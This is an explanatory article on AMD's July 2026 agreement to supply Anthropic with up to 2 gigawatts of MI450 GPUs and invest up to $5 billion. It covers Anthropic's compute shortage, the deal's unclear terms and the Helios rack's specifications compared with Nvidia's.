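# AMD's July 2026 deal to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of MI450 GPUs and invest up to $5 billion

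## AMD, Anthropic and how they came to the deal

On 22 July 2026, the American chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced that Anthropic will install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newest data center chips, the Instinct MI450 Series. Anthropic is to start deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the companies said their engineers would use Claude to speed up work on the software for AMD's chips. They published no price, but Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) gave the rough scale in its headline. The article called the arrangement the latest "so-called circular deal", in which a chipmaker invests in a company that is also among its biggest customers.

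### GPUs, training and inference

The MI450 is a graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. AI models need similar arithmetic. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers together. A computer can calculate each entry in the resulting table independently, so a GPU with thousands of small arithmetic units finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor (CPU), which has fewer, more versatile ones. The largest models don't fit in a single GPU's memory, so developers split them across many GPUs. These GPUs have to exchange results constantly, which makes the networking between chips almost as important as the chips themselves.

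Building a model is called training. The model predicts a piece of text, and the computer measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times, often for weeks on thousands of GPUs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the model processes the user's prompt and then produces its answer one fragment (a token) at a time, running through the parameters again for each token. A developer pays for a training run once, but its inference bill grows with every request.

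In her keynote at AMD's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), the conference that followed the announcement, chief executive Lisa Su estimated that inference would take roughly 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2026, the first year in which it would outweigh training. She attributed this partly to agents, AI systems that work towards a goal through dozens of steps and call on the model repeatedly. Su has a commercial interest in the estimate because AMD sells the chips that agents need, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own difficulties in 2026, which were largely in serving users.

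### Why the order is in gigawatts

A gigawatt is one billion watts, and a gigawatt of compute is the amount of AI hardware that a gigawatt of electrical power can run. Reuters reported that AMD executives have compared a gigawatt to the consumption of about 750,000 American homes and said that a gigawatt of compute can cost double-digit billions of dollars. Based on the comparison in *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts*, one gigawatt is also about the peak electricity demand of San Francisco. That article covered an earlier AMD order from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which AMD also announced in gigawatts in October 2025.

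The order is measured in gigawatts because many data centers run out of power before anything else; Su called power "the maximum limiter" in her keynote. A site's grid connection, transformers and cooling limit how many watts it can use, and raising that limit is slow, while the chips can change every year. An order in gigawatts therefore fixes how much power the buyer plans to use, but not how many chips that will take or how much computing they will do. Newer GPUs generally do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of 2027 hardware should do considerably more than a gigawatt of 2024 hardware.

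Scarce power also explains why companies order so far ahead. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* quoted the head of a cloud infrastructure firm, who had told the Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". Su said in remarks carried by Quartz that nobody can wake up wanting a gigawatt and have it the next day, and that a buyer has to plan "12, 18, 24 months in advance". OpenAI's order roughly fits the short end of that range. It dates from October 2025, and its first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Anthropic's first gigawatt is to begin between five and eleven months after the announcement. That is short notice by Su's standard, especially since she said the two companies were still working together to identify data centers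 for the chips.

### The second supplier

AMD is the second supplier of AI GPUs, a market Nvidia dominates. Its older strength is in CPUs, and Su claimed in the keynote that AMD took a record 46% of server market revenue in the latest quarter. AMD's total revenue was $10.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 38% from a year earlier, according to Barchart's *What a Major Anthropic Chip Deal Really Means for AMD Stock*.

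AMD's record in AI GPUs is patchier. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) recounts how Microsoft dropped the company after the MI300X, AMD's 2023 GPU, because of unreliable memory and poor software, and then skipped the next two models. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that tests AMD's software daily. The firm had once put AMD's chance of closing the gap with Nvidia at 0%, but by July 2026 the three saw "a great chance of success", provided AMD could get its new racks through a difficult start of production and give its own programmers enough GPUs.

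OpenAI and Meta had each signed up for 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware, and Microsoft returned on 20 July, two days before the Anthropic announcement, with a commitment to deploy the new racks at scale. Citi analyst Atif Malik argued in a note covered in Barchart's *Why AMD (AMD) Stock Is Up Today* that investors had yet to recognize AMD as "a legit second source in the GPU market". In purchasing, a second source is a supplier good enough that a buyer can turn to it when the first is sold out or too expensive, and Anthropic had good reason to look for one in 2026.

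### A developer short of capacity

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells Claude to individuals by subscription and to businesses through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Its programming tool, Claude Code, had a surge of users in early 2026, and Anthropic's hardware did not keep up with demand.

For nearly an hour and a half on 21 January 2026, some users of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got errors or slow responses. The company attributed this to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand" in *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026). Its engineers solved the problem by adding serving resources, so Anthropic evidently still had spare hardware that day but had allocated too little of it to this model.

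Anthropic began having frequent outages in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time, compared with an industry standard of 99.99%. Over a 30-day month, that is about seven and a half hours of downtime instead of about four minutes. Some business customers left for OpenAI.

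Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Anthropic had also tightened usage limits during peak hours, and that some users had complained. The article cited an internal memo in which the revenue chief of OpenAI, a competitor, said Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing capacity. Anthropic was badly placed, but the shortage affected everyone. GPU prices had risen 48% by one index, and OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, to free up capacity for other products.

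The outages and rationing are stronger evidence of the shortage than the complaints from many users that Claude's answers were getting worse. Some users suspected Anthropic of degrading the models to save on hardware, which it denied. Fortune (2026) reported that later in April the company traced the decline in Claude Code to three engineering missteps of its own and reset usage limits for all subscribers. Unless that account is false, the drop in quality is weak evidence that the company was short of GPUs.

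Anthropic's next moves suggest it was in a hurry. In May it agreed to rent all the computing power of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, which gave it 300 megawatts of new capacity. According to a Reuters source, Meta was in talks in July to lease Anthropic computing power in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its computing, gave a similar reason for the AMD order: "Access to compute is central to keeping Claude at the frontier and meeting demand". The first AMD gigawatt is more than three times the size of the Colossus 1 rental. But none of the AMD capacity was due to arrive before 2027, so it could not help the customers who ran into limits in 2026.

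### How the deal surfaced

Rumors of the order circulated three months before the announcement. On 17 April Wccftech's *AMD's Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer* (2026) reported "recent chatter" that Anthropic would take MI450 GPUs, and gave tight supply as the reason. The Technology Express' *AMD Targets Anthropic Deal With MI450 AI Chips* said the rumor rested on Anthropic's job ads in GPU optimization and on investors' discussion of a deal since mid-April. This was weak evidence, since a company that already ran Nvidia GPUs would want such engineers anyway, and neither AMD nor Anthropic confirmed anything. Shan and colleagues later wrote that SemiAnalysis had listed Anthropic as a future AMD customer at about this time, in a forecasting model of the AI chip market.

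More solid evidence emerged on Sunday 19 July, when SemiAnalysis reported that a configuration file in an AMD senior director's public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, listed Anthropic as a "customer". The file gave Anthropic 30 priority points, the maximum, which put it in the same tier as giants such as Meta. Tom's Hardware, which recounted the episode, did not explain what the points governed. Presumably they moved a customer's requests up an internal queue. Anthropic's publicly known chip suppliers at the time were Nvidia, Amazon and Google.

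The file was good evidence that somebody at AMD counted Anthropic among the company's most important customers, but much weaker evidence of a large new order, because the entry as reported listed no product or quantity. It could also have described a company that was only trying out AMD's existing chips, some of which Anthropic was already using. Three days later the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the deal, and the companies announced it the same day.

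AMD's press release was the first official confirmation that Anthropic already used AMD's GPUs, which settled the question raised by the file. AMD wrote that the new deployment "builds on Anthropic's existing use of AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs", the generation before the MI450 Series. AMD did not say in the release how many of these GPUs Anthropic had, when it had started using them, or what it used them for.

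On stage with Su the next day, Brown said that moving to a new kind of chip is normally a big effort, so Anthropic had run its own evaluation of the MI355X while it was considering AMD. One engineer connected a rack provided by AMD to Claude, told Claude to get the machine working and left it going over the weekend. Brown said the resulting graph showed the performance of Anthropic's "leading model" on the rack "going up and up and up". Su said she had asked her staff whether they were helping the engineer, and learned that Anthropic had said it needed no help.

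Both of them were speaking at a sales event, and Brown gave no performance figures. His is still the most specific account of the earlier use, though the only quantity he mentioned was one rack. The purpose seems to have been inference, since Shan and colleagues described the weekend's work as setting up Anthropic's internal inference software on AMD hardware. In November, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported that one of Anthropic's models had got prompt processing, the first stage of inference, running on MI355X GPUs in about three days. This may well be the same work. In July, neither company gave a total or a starting date for the earlier use. Tom's Hardware took the press release to mean that Claude workloads were already running on AMD chips. That is true of a test rack running a Claude model, but it is unclear whether paying customers'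 requests ever reached those chips.

The trial helps explain the timing. A shortage gave Anthropic a motive to buy almost anyone's GPUs, but the shortage dated back to at least the winter, and AMD's chips were of little use without software to run Claude on them. If one engineer could make a serious start on that software in a weekend, the main obstacle to adding another supplier had become much smaller. Asked on stage why Anthropic was doing the deal now, Brown first praised the new AMD racks and then told this story.

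AMD's shares rose slightly on the day of the news, by 2.4% according to Reuters and 1.45% according to Barchart. Quartz's figure of 8.11% therefore looks like an error. Morningstar's *AMD* (2026) called the partnership "a clear net positive" but left its estimate of the shares' value unchanged. It suggested that some investors were perhaps disappointed because the order was a third the size of OpenAI's or Meta's.

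## What the agreement says and what it leaves out

AMD announced the deal in a press release but did not publish the contract with it. The Wall Street Journal has since reported some supply terms from its own sources, and securities filings from both companies later added facts about the money. The filings are the most reliable source for the amounts. The Journal's details are the most informative about how Anthropic will get the hardware, but AMD left them out of its release.

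### A ceiling and a starting date

In the release, AMD described a partnership to deploy "up to 2 gigawatts" of MI450 Series GPUs, "with deployment of the first gigawatt beginning in the first half of 2027". The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and the 2027 date applies only to the start of the first gigawatt's deployment, not its completion. The wording would allow Anthropic to switch on one rack in June 2027 and take years over the rest, though that is unlikely. AMD gave no date for the second gigawatt.

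Some coverage made the deal sound firmer than AMD's announcement did. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) left both of AMD's upper limits out of its headline, and its summary read "First GW ships H1 2027". A reader would take that to mean that AMD will deliver the whole first gigawatt by the end of June 2027. Tom's Hardware called the order a "2 gigawatt commitment". Quartz kept closer to the announcement and wrote that deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in that half-year. If only a few hundred megawatts are running in July 2027, AMD will have kept to its announcement, but readers of the firmer coverage may think it missed a target.

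AMD also said that Anthropic will "deploy" the racks, which could mean renting or owning them, and avoided the word "buy". Reuters' *AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, WSJ reports* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) both reported that Anthropic would buy the chips. If the Journal's account of the supply is right, Anthropic will buy only some of them.

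In its announcement, AMD described only itself as "committed". It has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future", whereas Anthropic "will deploy" the hardware. AMD also listed the size and timing of the deployment among its forward-looking statements, which means it published the 2 gigawatts as a forecast. A 1995 US law largely shields such forecasts from shareholder lawsuits, provided the company adds adequate warnings. American companies include such lists in most announcements, so this one isn't a sign that AMD doubted the deal.

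AMD was more specific about the equipment. Anthropic will install complete Helios racks, which are AMD's cabinets of GPUs designed to work as one machine, with AMD's own CPUs, networking and software. Both gigawatts are for the MI450 Series. By contrast, in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, AMD tied only the first gigawatt of each of its OpenAI and Meta deals to that generation. AMD releases new data center GPUs so often that, unless the companies change the terms, Anthropic would have little reason to want the second gigawatt several years from now.

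### Firm order or option

A supply deal can bind the buyer to different degrees. Under a firm order, Anthropic would have to pay AMD even if it no longer wanted the hardware. Under an option, Anthropic could decide later whether to buy, and AMD would have to supply the racks on agreed terms if it did. The companies may also have agreed only to a shared plan, under which neither owes the other anything for a given purchase until Anthropic signs the order.

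AMD's announcement doesn't make clear which of these applies to either gigawatt. BTW Media, a minor trade outlet, argued that the deal looks more like a bundle of options than a finished sale, and noted that the companies had disclosed no firm minimum purchase. The contract may well contain a minimum that they haven't published.

AMD's accounts are better evidence, though indirect. Listed companies have to report how much revenue they have under contract but haven't yet earned, though they can leave out contracts they expect to last a year or less. In the 10-Q, AMD reported $222 million as of 27 June 2026. Its multi-year agreements with OpenAI and Meta were in place by then, and one gigawatt of compute can cost more than $10 billion. Even if only part of that money goes to AMD, a firm multi-year order for a single gigawatt should have made the figure many times larger.

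The most likely explanation is that these big agreements are frameworks under which the customer, or a cloud company buying on its behalf, places shorter orders batch by batch. This fits AMD's 10-Q, in which the company wrote that each of the two customers "intends to deploy" up to 6 gigawatts.

The Anthropic deal came after 27 June, so it isn't in the $222 million, and its terms could be stricter. But AMD used the same "up to" wording for all three customers. The companies were also still looking for data centers in July, which would have made it hard to sign a firm delivery schedule for the full amount. On this evidence, the first gigawatt is probably a plan that both companies are preparing for, with purchase orders to follow, and the second is closer to an option. A confidential minimum could make the first gigawatt firmer.

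AMD's release contains no penalty or exit terms either. By contrast, AMD reported $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments of its own at the end of June, with $17.4 billion due in the rest of 2026, and wrote that cancelling them would bring "significant penalties". Most of this is for silicon wafers and components, and the rest includes rented cloud capacity and software licenses. The total covers all of AMD's products and predates the Anthropic deal, but it suggests that AMD may have to pay for parts before Anthropic has to take the finished racks. That risk is small while GPUs are scarce, because AMD could sell the racks to somebody else, but it would be much larger in a slump.

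AMD gave OpenAI and Meta each a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent per share. They earn the shares in stages, as they buy GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, so they have a reason to complete their purchases. Anthropic seems to lack that reason, because AMD announced no warrant for it.

BTW Media wrote that AMD would invest in Anthropic through share purchases "linked to deployment milestones", which would give Anthropic a similar incentive. AMD's release mentions no milestones. In the 10-Q, however, AMD reported that it had made investment commitments of up to $5.0 billion after the end of June. These were "subject to certain conditions", and AMD expected to carry them out through its 2028 financial year. AMD didn't name the recipient in that passage, but the amount and timing match the Anthropic deal.

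Installing the 2027 racks can't have been a condition for all of AMD's investment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) reports that Anthropic named AMD as a proposed buyer of about $2.5 billion of shares, in a private sale timed to close with its stock market listing. That was in November, before deployment of the first gigawatt was to start. The conditions for this half must have been something else, perhaps the listing or an early purchase order. The other half could still depend on deployment milestones.

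### Buying some racks and renting others

Anthropic will use some of the chips at its own data centers and lease capacity from cloud companies and neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI hardware), according to Reuters, citing the Journal. Reuters called the leased capacity "additional," which could mean it is on top of the 2 gigawatts. Quartz, working from the same Journal report, wrote that Anthropic would acquire some chips outright and secure "the remainder" through these companies, which puts the leased capacity within the 2 gigawatts. Quartz's version is the more natural reading. Neither article gave the split between Anthropic's own data centers and leased capacity.

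If Anthropic buys a rack, it has to finance the purchase, find a building with enough power and cooling, and bear the loss in value when newer GPUs come out. If it rents, a cloud company takes on these problems and charges Anthropic for using the machine, which spreads the cost over time. The cloud company wants a profit, though, and Anthropic usually has less control over how the machines are set up. Renting also suits a company that grew as fast as Anthropic did in 2026, because a cloud company may already have a site with power.

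Whether Anthropic buys the racks or rents them matters less to AMD, which sells them either way. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) listed Microsoft, Oracle, Vultr and TensorWave among the companies deploying Helios racks. If Anthropic rents from one of them, a total of the announced gigawatts could count the same racks twice, once in that company's purchases and once in Anthropic's 2 gigawatts.

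AMD already gives customers credit for hardware that others buy. The OpenAI and Meta warrants also reward GPU purchases made "indirectly through authorized third-parties", as AMD put it in the 10-Q. Anyone who adds up all of AMD's announced deals may therefore be counting some racks twice. (AMD's list of companies deploying Helios also included Anthropic, whose first gigawatt was at least five months from starting. "Deployed" in these announcements evidently covers plans.)

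Anthropic's reasons for wanting its own sites became clearer on 26 October, when it published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers were Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, but also compete with it. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete.

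AMD has no model that competes with Claude, so buying racks directly from it avoids much of this problem. Renting AMD racks from Microsoft would reintroduce it. A neocloud is less likely to have a competing model, which may be why the Journal's sources mentioned neoclouds as well as the large cloud companies.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence on these suppliers through a program called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will secure the real estate and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. Forlini described the program as essentially Anthropic "standing up its own data centers", though Anthropic won't own the buildings. Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for the program around 30 September 2026. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year.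 Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its investment in compute and to be cheaper in the long run.

The Journal reported in July that some AMD chips would go to Anthropic's own data centers, and it may well have meant sites of this kind, which Anthropic controls as a tenant. The timing fits, since Anthropic signed the first Direct contracts about ten weeks after the AMD announcement and at least three months before the first AMD gigawatt was to begin. Anthropic made purchase commitments as well as signing leases, which suggests that it is buying some of the equipment itself, as the Journal reported for the AMD chips. AMD was also in talks to guarantee Anthropic's future data center leases, which makes the most sense if Anthropic will rent the buildings that house AMD's racks.

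None of this confirms that the AMD racks are part of Direct, which may be mainly for other chips. Forlini named Broadcom as Anthropic's largest infrastructure partner in 2026, with $42 billion of potential financing, and Broadcom supplies Anthropic with capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic has also built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, across different cloud providers, so it could use AMD racks almost anywhere.

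The racks that Anthropic buys will probably go in Direct sites. It is less clear where the rented racks will go, because a neocloud could also be the partner that runs a Direct site. In that case, the main difference between Anthropic's "own" data centers and rented capacity would be who paid for the racks.

AMD has also been leasing data centers. It reported in its 10-Q that after the end of June it signed leases worth $9.5 billion in future payments. These leases start in 2027 and 2028 and run for up to 16 years. AMD had already signed another $4.5 billion of leases for data centers and other property that had not yet begun. The dates of the new leases would suit Anthropic's deployment, and the two companies were looking for sites together. But AMD didn't say what the new leases were for, and it also needs data centers for its own engineers, so the connection is only a guess.

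### What AMD's announcement left out

When AMD reported its results on 4 August, it repeated the "up to 2 gigawatts" without adding any terms. The July announcement had left out:

- **The price.** AMD gave no figure per GPU, per rack or for the whole order, so the "tens of billions" in the press is an estimate. It is also impossible to tell whether Anthropic got a discount as well as an investment.
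- **Any minimum purchase, deposit, penalty or right to cancel.** These terms would settle how firm each gigawatt is.
- **The schedule after the first racks.** AMD gave no completion date for the first gigawatt and no dates for the second.
- **The locations.** AMD named no sites, and in July the companies may not yet have had contracts for all of them.
- **Who will own and run the hardware.** AMD did not give the split between bought and rented racks or name any cloud company or neocloud that will supply them.
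- **What the 2 gigawatts measure.** The figure could be the power that the racks draw or the power of the whole site, including cooling. The second reading would mean fewer GPUs.
- **The conditions on AMD's investment.** The release had only the ceiling of $5 billion and the words "in the future", with no share price or milestones.
- **What the racks will do.** Brown spoke of both "training and serving Claude" but gave no proportions.
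- **What AMD will pay for Claude.** AMD promised to adopt it "broadly" across its engineering and product teams, which would presumably make AMD a paying customer of Anthropic. It announced no amount, and it described the joint software work only as "multiyear".

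## The MI450 chips and the Helios racks

The GPU in Anthropic's Helios racks will be the MI455X, part of what AMD calls the MI450 Series. AMD launched the chip and the rack on 23 July 2026, one day after announcing the deal, and the first racks shipped in early November, according to Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*. Because so few racks are in use, nearly all the public numbers are specifications rather than measurements of working machines. AMD calculates these specifications from the design, and they give the most the hardware could do if nothing slowed it down.

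### The MI455X

The MI455X is a package of 12 pieces of silicon with memory mounted beside them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses N2, its 2-nanometer process, to make the eight pieces that do the calculations, according to AMD's white paper on the design. The pieces that hold data and connect the others use older 3-nanometer technology. A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per calculation, which matters to a buyer short of electricity. AMD puts the total at 320 billion transistors, 72% more than in the MI355X, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026). Rubin, Nvidia's GPU of the same year, has 336 billion but is made entirely with 3-nanometer technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

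Twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the silicon. AMD specifies 432 gigabytes (GB) in total, which the GPU can read at up to 23.3 terabytes per second (TB/s). The MI355X has 288 GB and 8 TB/s, so capacity grew by half while bandwidth almost tripled. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* reports that each stack of HBM4, the latest type, has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 7.6 billion bits per second. Across 12 stacks, that comes to 23.3 TB/s. The MI355X had eight stacks with half as many connections each, so AMD increased bandwidth by tripling the number of connections and running them at about the same speed.

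### FP8 and FP4

Chipmakers give a GPU's calculation speed in FLOPS, which are floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second. Floating point is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some bits for the size of a number and others for its digits. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4, whereas scientific software often uses 64. The 16 patterns possible with four bits stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives in the standard FP4 format. These values are much too coarse to represent a model's parameters directly.

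To get around this, small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. Suppose the factor for a block is 1/64. A parameter of 0.05 equals 3.2 sixty-fourths, so the software stores a 3, which the GPU later treats as 3/64, or about 0.047, an error of 6%. Many small errors like this often do little harm to a large model's answers, though developers have to check. AMD's versions, MXFP8 and MXFP4, normally use blocks of 32 numbers. For FP4, the MI455X can also use blocks of 16 and finer scale factors, which reduce the rounding error. AMD wrote that this makes FP4 practical for training as well as inference.

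With fewer bits per number, a model takes up less memory and the GPU can do more calculations at once. AMD specifies 20.13 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 40.26 in FP4, four times the MI355X's speed in each format. (One petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second.) The FP4 figure assumes that each of the GPU's 256 processing units does 65,536 operations per cycle at the top clock speed of 2.4 billion cycles per second. AMD labels the figures "peak theoretical", and real programs run slower because the units spend some of their time waiting for data.

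The MI455X has 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the MI355X. In 16-bit formats it calculates only twice as fast, so it has more bandwidth per calculation. ServeTheHome wrote that such an increase is rare among GPUs, but it doesn't extend to FP4 and FP8, where the MI455X calculates four times as fast and has about a quarter less bandwidth per calculation. Memory bandwidth could therefore limit the MI455X more often than the MI355X in the formats that matter most for cheap inference.

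### How many GPUs a model needs

To run a model quickly, its parameters have to fit in GPU memory. Nvidia gives the size of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as 1 trillion parameters. In FP8 each parameter takes one byte, so a model of this size needs about 1,000 GB, ignoring the small extra space for scale factors:

- **On MI355X GPUs**, 1,000 ÷ 288 is about 3.5, so the model needs four GPUs, with 152 GB left over.
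- **On MI455X GPUs**, 1,000 ÷ 432 is about 2.3, so it needs three, with 296 GB left over.

In FP4 the model shrinks to 500 GB and needs two GPUs of either kind. Two MI455X GPUs would have 364 GB left over, compared with 76 GB for two of the older GPUs. The GPUs also have to store intermediate results for every open conversation, known as the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. With more free memory, the two MI455X GPUs could keep far more conversations going, or much longer ones. These GPU counts are minimums, and operators often spread a model over more GPUs to make it faster.

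Memory bandwidth limits the speed of each answer because the GPU has to read the parameters it uses for every token. At their specified bandwidths, an MI455X needs about 19 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, and an MI355X needs 36. If a model filled the memory and used every parameter for every token, one user could get at most about 54 tokens per second from the MI455X and 28 from the MI355X.

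Operators can ease this limit by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. Many models also have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for any one token. The MI455X also helps a little because it can send the result of one memory read to several processing units at once.

Bigger models can also be too large for one server. Nvidia bases one of its training projections on a model with 10 trillion parameters, which in FP8 would fill at least 35 MI355X GPUs or 24 MI455X GPUs. AMD's MI355X servers hold eight GPUs each, so the model would have to be split across five servers with fairly slow connections between them. Twenty-four MI455X GPUs take up a third of one Helios rack.

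### Inside a Helios rack

A Helios cabinet is 1.2 meters wide, about twice the width of an ordinary server rack, and follows Meta's Open Rack Wide standard. It holds 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one of AMD's EPYC "Venice" CPUs. Six more trays, with two network switches each, sit between the upper and lower compute trays. AMD's specifications for the whole rack are the figures for one GPU multiplied by 72, which gives about 31 TB of HBM4 and up to 2.9 exaFLOPS in FP4 or 1.4 in FP8 (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS).

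The CPUs prepare data, manage storage and assign work to the GPUs. AMD's developer blog lists Venice chips with "up to 256 cores" and up to 36 TB of ordinary memory per rack. The white paper, which is more specific about the Helios tray, lists a faster-running 96-core version with 1 TB of memory, or 18 TB per rack. The connection between the CPU and each GPU has about 1% of the bandwidth of the GPU's own memory. That is too slow for parameters in constant use but could be fast enough for the KV cache of a paused conversation.

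Pensando is AMD's networking brand. Each GPU can have up to three Pensando "Vulcano" network cards, which connect it to GPUs in other racks. A separate card in each tray carries users' requests and the model's responses.

AMD's website describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale", although AMD also talks about it as a product. Other manufacturers build and brand the racks and can change parts of them. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will use its own switch, designed with Broadcom. AMD's July announcement named no manufacturer for Anthropic's racks.

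### Links inside the rack and between racks

Scaling up means adding GPUs to one closely connected machine, and scaling out means connecting many such machines. GPUs on a scale-up network can read and write each other's memory directly, while GPUs on a scale-out network exchange messages through network cards, which copy data from one machine to another. AMD specifies 3.6 TB/s per GPU for scale-up and 0.6 TB/s for scale-out, counting traffic in both directions, so links inside the rack are six times as fast.

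The difference matters because of how often GPUs communicate. When several GPUs share a model's multiplications, each calculates part of the result, and they combine the parts before going on to the next layer. A large model can have dozens of layers and repeats the process for every token, so even short delays add up. Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic, since the expert that processes a token may be on any of the GPUs. Operators try to keep this work within one scale-up group, leaving less frequent exchanges to the scale-out network. In training, for example, racks can process different batches of text and then pool their adjustments to the parameters.

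The 72 GPUs in a Helios rack don't behave quite like one giant GPU, because each can receive data from its neighbors at up to 1.8 TB/s, compared with 23.3 TB/s from its own memory. Software has to place data carefully, because a program that treated the rack's 31 TB of memory as one uniform pool would run slowly.

### Why 72 is new for AMD, and difficult

AMD calls the MI455X its first GPU designed for a whole rack. The earlier MI355X had seven scale-up links, one to each of the other seven GPUs in its server. Direct links are impractical for much larger groups, since 72 GPUs would need 71 links each. AMD did sell racks of MI355X GPUs, but these were usually eight-GPU servers connected by a scale-out network, so bandwidth per GPU fell from 1.07 TB/s within a server to 0.1 TB/s between servers. In Helios, all 72 GPUs in a rack share a scale-up network, so bandwidth drops only between racks.

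Helios replaces the direct links with switches. Each GPU has 36 links, three to each of the rack's 12 switches, so data can go from any GPU to any other through one switch. If the rest of the network is idle, two GPUs can use all their links to exchange data. Two MI355X GPUs had only the single 153 GB/s link between them.

This takes 2,592 copper links per rack. Copper can carry such fast signals only over short distances, so the GPUs have to sit close together. That concentrates a lot of heat in one cabinet, as each GPU draws more than 2 kilowatts by ServeTheHome's estimate. Helios uses liquid cooling. The trays plug into power, coolant and data connections at the back, so technicians can replace a tray without rewiring the rack.

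For the scale-up network, AMD uses UALink, an open standard for traffic between GPUs, but runs it over Ethernet, the technology of ordinary computer networks. In June, Tom's Hardware warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could hold Helios back. AMD responds in the white paper that its interface is a slimmed-down version made only for short links between GPUs, without the bulk of a general network card. AMD calls the interface "low-latency" but gives no figure for the delay, so the concern remains plausible.

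A bigger machine also has more parts that can fail during a job. According to AMD, the network can route data around a broken link, switch or switch tray. If a compute tray fails, the GPUs working on the same job may have to go back to their last saved state, while the rest of the rack keeps running. AMD designed the rack to work this way but has published no failure rates. Nvidia has more experience, since its 2026 rack uses the third generation of its 72-GPU design.

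### Helios and Nvidia's 2026 rack

Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also links 72 GPUs. All the figures in the table are manufacturers' specifications, not measurements. The MI355X server's figures are AMD's figures for one GPU multiplied by eight.

| | AMD MI355X server | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one scale-up group | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| HBM capacity | 2.3 TB | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
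| HBM bandwidth | 64 TB/s | 1,670 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 speed | 81 petaFLOPS | 2,900 petaFLOPS | 2,520 petaFLOPS |
| Peak FP8 speed | 40 petaFLOPS | 1,450 petaFLOPS | 1,260 petaFLOPS |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 43 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |

Helios leads in every row where the two racks differ. Its 50% advantage in memory capacity is the most dependable because capacity, unlike speed, doesn't vary with the workload. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB, the same as an MI355X, so the 1-trillion-parameter model in FP8 would need four Rubin GPUs instead of three MI455X GPUs.

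The lead in FP4 depends on which of Nvidia's figures one uses. Nvidia advertises 3,600 petaFLOPS for inference but specifies in a footnote that this is a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the GPU can skip some calculations, typically because they involve zeros. AMD's 2,900 is a "dense" figure, which counts only the calculations that the GPU performs. Tom's Hardware put Helios behind Nvidia's rack in computing speed in June, presumably because it compared AMD's dense figure with Nvidia's sparse one. Nvidia's dense figure is 2,520, which puts Helios 15% ahead.

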